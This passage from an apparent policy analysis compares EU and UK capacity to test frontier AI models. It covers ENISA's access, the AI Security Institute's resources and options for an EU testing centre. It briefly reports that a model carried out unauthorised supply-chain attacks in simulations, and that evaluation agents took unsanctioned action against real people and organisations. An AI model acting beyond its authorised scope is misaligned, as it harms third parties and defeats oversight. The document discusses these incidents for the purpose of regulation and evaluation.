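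This was progress, but it covers only part of what the EU needs. ENISA is a cybersecurity agency, so its tests are unlikely to show whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission has said which safeguards ENISA's version of Mythos 5 has, and those safeguards could affect the test results. ENISA supports the Commission department that includes the AI Office, so the people who enforce the Act may see its findings. There is no public sign that panel members can use the models or read those findings.

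The AI Act gives the Commission, not ENISA, the power to evaluate models, and Anthropic agreed in principle to give ENISA access two months before that power took effect. The Next Web therefore gave the Act too much credit when it treated the access as an early example of the Act at work. The prospect of enforcement may have helped secure the access, but the Commission hasn't said so.

The American order also raises doubts about whether the EU controls this access. Only two of the panel's 60 members are listed as US nationals, so a similar order could shut out almost the whole panel. The Commission's legal powers would help less against an unwilling US government than against an unwilling company. A company that received conflicting orders from Washington and Brussels might withdraw its model from the EU.

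### The UK has the staff but not the law

The AI Security Institute does much of what people hope the panel will do. It has more than 100 technical staff, priority access to computing resources worth over £1.5 billion, and a budget of £66 million a year. It spends the equivalent of the Commission's whole €9.08 million tender in about six weeks.

| | UK AI Security Institute | AI Office safety unit | Scientific panel |
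| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | Over 100 technical staff | About 40 staff | 60 part-time members, equal to perhaps three to seven full-time jobs |
| Known funding | £66 million a year | €9.08 million tender for outside help | Fees for requested tasks, and expenses |
| Access to models | Before release, by agreement with companies | Can demand access since August 2026 | None of its own |
| Published tests of named models | Many | None known | None known |
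| Legal power over companies | None | Information requests, evaluations, corrective measures and fines | None |

By December 2025, the AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 advanced models. In spring 2026 it published cyber evaluations of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and in July it published one of the Chinese model Kimi K3 with the US government's testing centre. In September it reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The British government had published its own results on a Mythos model months before ENISA could start testing one.

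The UK institute describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. It can't order a company to provide a model or fix a problem, and it can't fine a company for refusing. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, Taylor (2026) describes the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. A company that disliked the institute's findings could stop cooperating, whereas in the EU it would risk a fine.

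In 2026, the institute's voluntary access produced more public evidence about frontier models than the EU's legal powers did, though those powers began only in August and the Commission may have to keep test results confidential while it investigates. The powers will be most useful if a company stops cooperating, provided the Commission has people ready to do the testing.

The institute's experience also shows that testing requires secure infrastructure as well as expertise. During a routine cyber evaluation, its AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". The institute has since changed the security of its tests and says more work remains. Since this happened at a specialised institute, panel members shouldn't run such tests on a university network.

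### Are the Commission's tools enough?

*Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Virkkunen repeatedly said at a summit in Dublin in October that the AI Act was enough to deal with the risks of autonomous AI agents. One argument for this view is that the Commission doesn't need a large laboratory if it can demand access and hire specialists when it needs them. Hjalmar Wijk and two other outside researchers supported this argument when they investigated the Hugging Face attack, showing that a few good people with enough access can learn a great deal in days.

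But those researchers came from organisations that study AI risks full-time. The Commission can't count on such people being available when an incident happens, and it needs its own experts to choose them, decide what to ask them and judge their answers.

Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the same party as Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, said on a podcast that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted. As Uuk summarised it, Voss thinks the Commission's working methods don't suit a technology that changes so fast. The New York Times report in the same newsletter attributed the problem to limited staff and money, and found that the AI Office was still building the know-how it needs. More staff would help with these shortages but would do little about slow procedures, such as the steps the panel must take to obtain a single document.

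Two of the Commission's own advisory groups, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies and the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors, have also asked for more capacity. Their joint statement of 16 November, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, calls for Europe to be able to evaluate AI "independently of the companies and non-European actors" that develop it, with stronger expertise and evaluation infrastructure. It also calls for effective enforcement of the existing Act. This is compatible with Virkkunen's view, because a regulator can have the right legal powers but lack the means to use them.

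The November open letter that Uuk summarised called more specifically for the capacity to verify providers' claims. Neither the panel nor ENISA clearly provides that capacity now. Checking a compute figure requires company records, and repeating an evaluation requires the same model version, the same tools and a comparable amount of compute.

Martino Lena argues that even access would not cover the judgements companies make about what "safe" means, which evaluations count as conclusive and when to stop testing, which they don't have to disclose as decisions. Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them. Panel members could help with this using relatively little time or equipment, because people who design evaluations know where such choices arise.

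### Should the EU set up a permanent institute?

Most current proposals would add capacity without creating an EU safety institute. Hungary has suggested placing EU safety teams inside frontier labs. This would give officials closer access to unreleased models, but either the companies would have to agree or the EU would need a clear legal basis for placing them there. The teams would also need staff who could recognise a problem.

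*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), by an independent group of experts, makes guaranteed access to frontier AI a central aim. It focuses on foreign models because building competitive European ones would be extremely expensive. Von der Leyen has called for international collaboration on testing, according to The News International's *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (2026). The EU has also backed a Finnish and Norwegian initiative for an international body to monitor AI safety. Countries could share the cost of testing through such a body, but the EU wouldn't control what it tested.

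Some of the new capacity is national. Germany formally decided on 8 June 2026 to establish an AI safety and security institute, a week after the Commission appointed the panel. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei et al., 2026) describes the institute's scope as unsettled and discusses setting it up as a GmbH, a German limited company, to allow more flexible pay and working arrangements. Pay matters because a public institute has to recruit from the same small group of people as the AI companies.

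An EU agency modelled on EFSA would be separate from the Commission and could publish findings that the Commission might prefer to withhold. But it would need new legislation, which could take years. It would not solve the pay problem, because EU agencies generally follow the same staff rules as the Commission. It would also have to compete for specialists with the German and UK institutes and the AI Office.

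A testing centre within the Joint Research Centre, which has no enforcement role, would be quicker to set up. With perhaps 50 evaluators, a secure computing environment and a budget for long tests, it could maintain the contractors' tools and examine models that the AI Office has the power to access. It would still be part of the Commission, which should therefore commit to publishing the results unless they would help attackers or reveal trade secrets.

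Panel members could help choose the tests and challenge the results, which suits part-time experts much better than running the tests. If a test revealed a danger and the AI Office was slow to respond, members who had reviewed the work would have solid evidence for a qualified alert.
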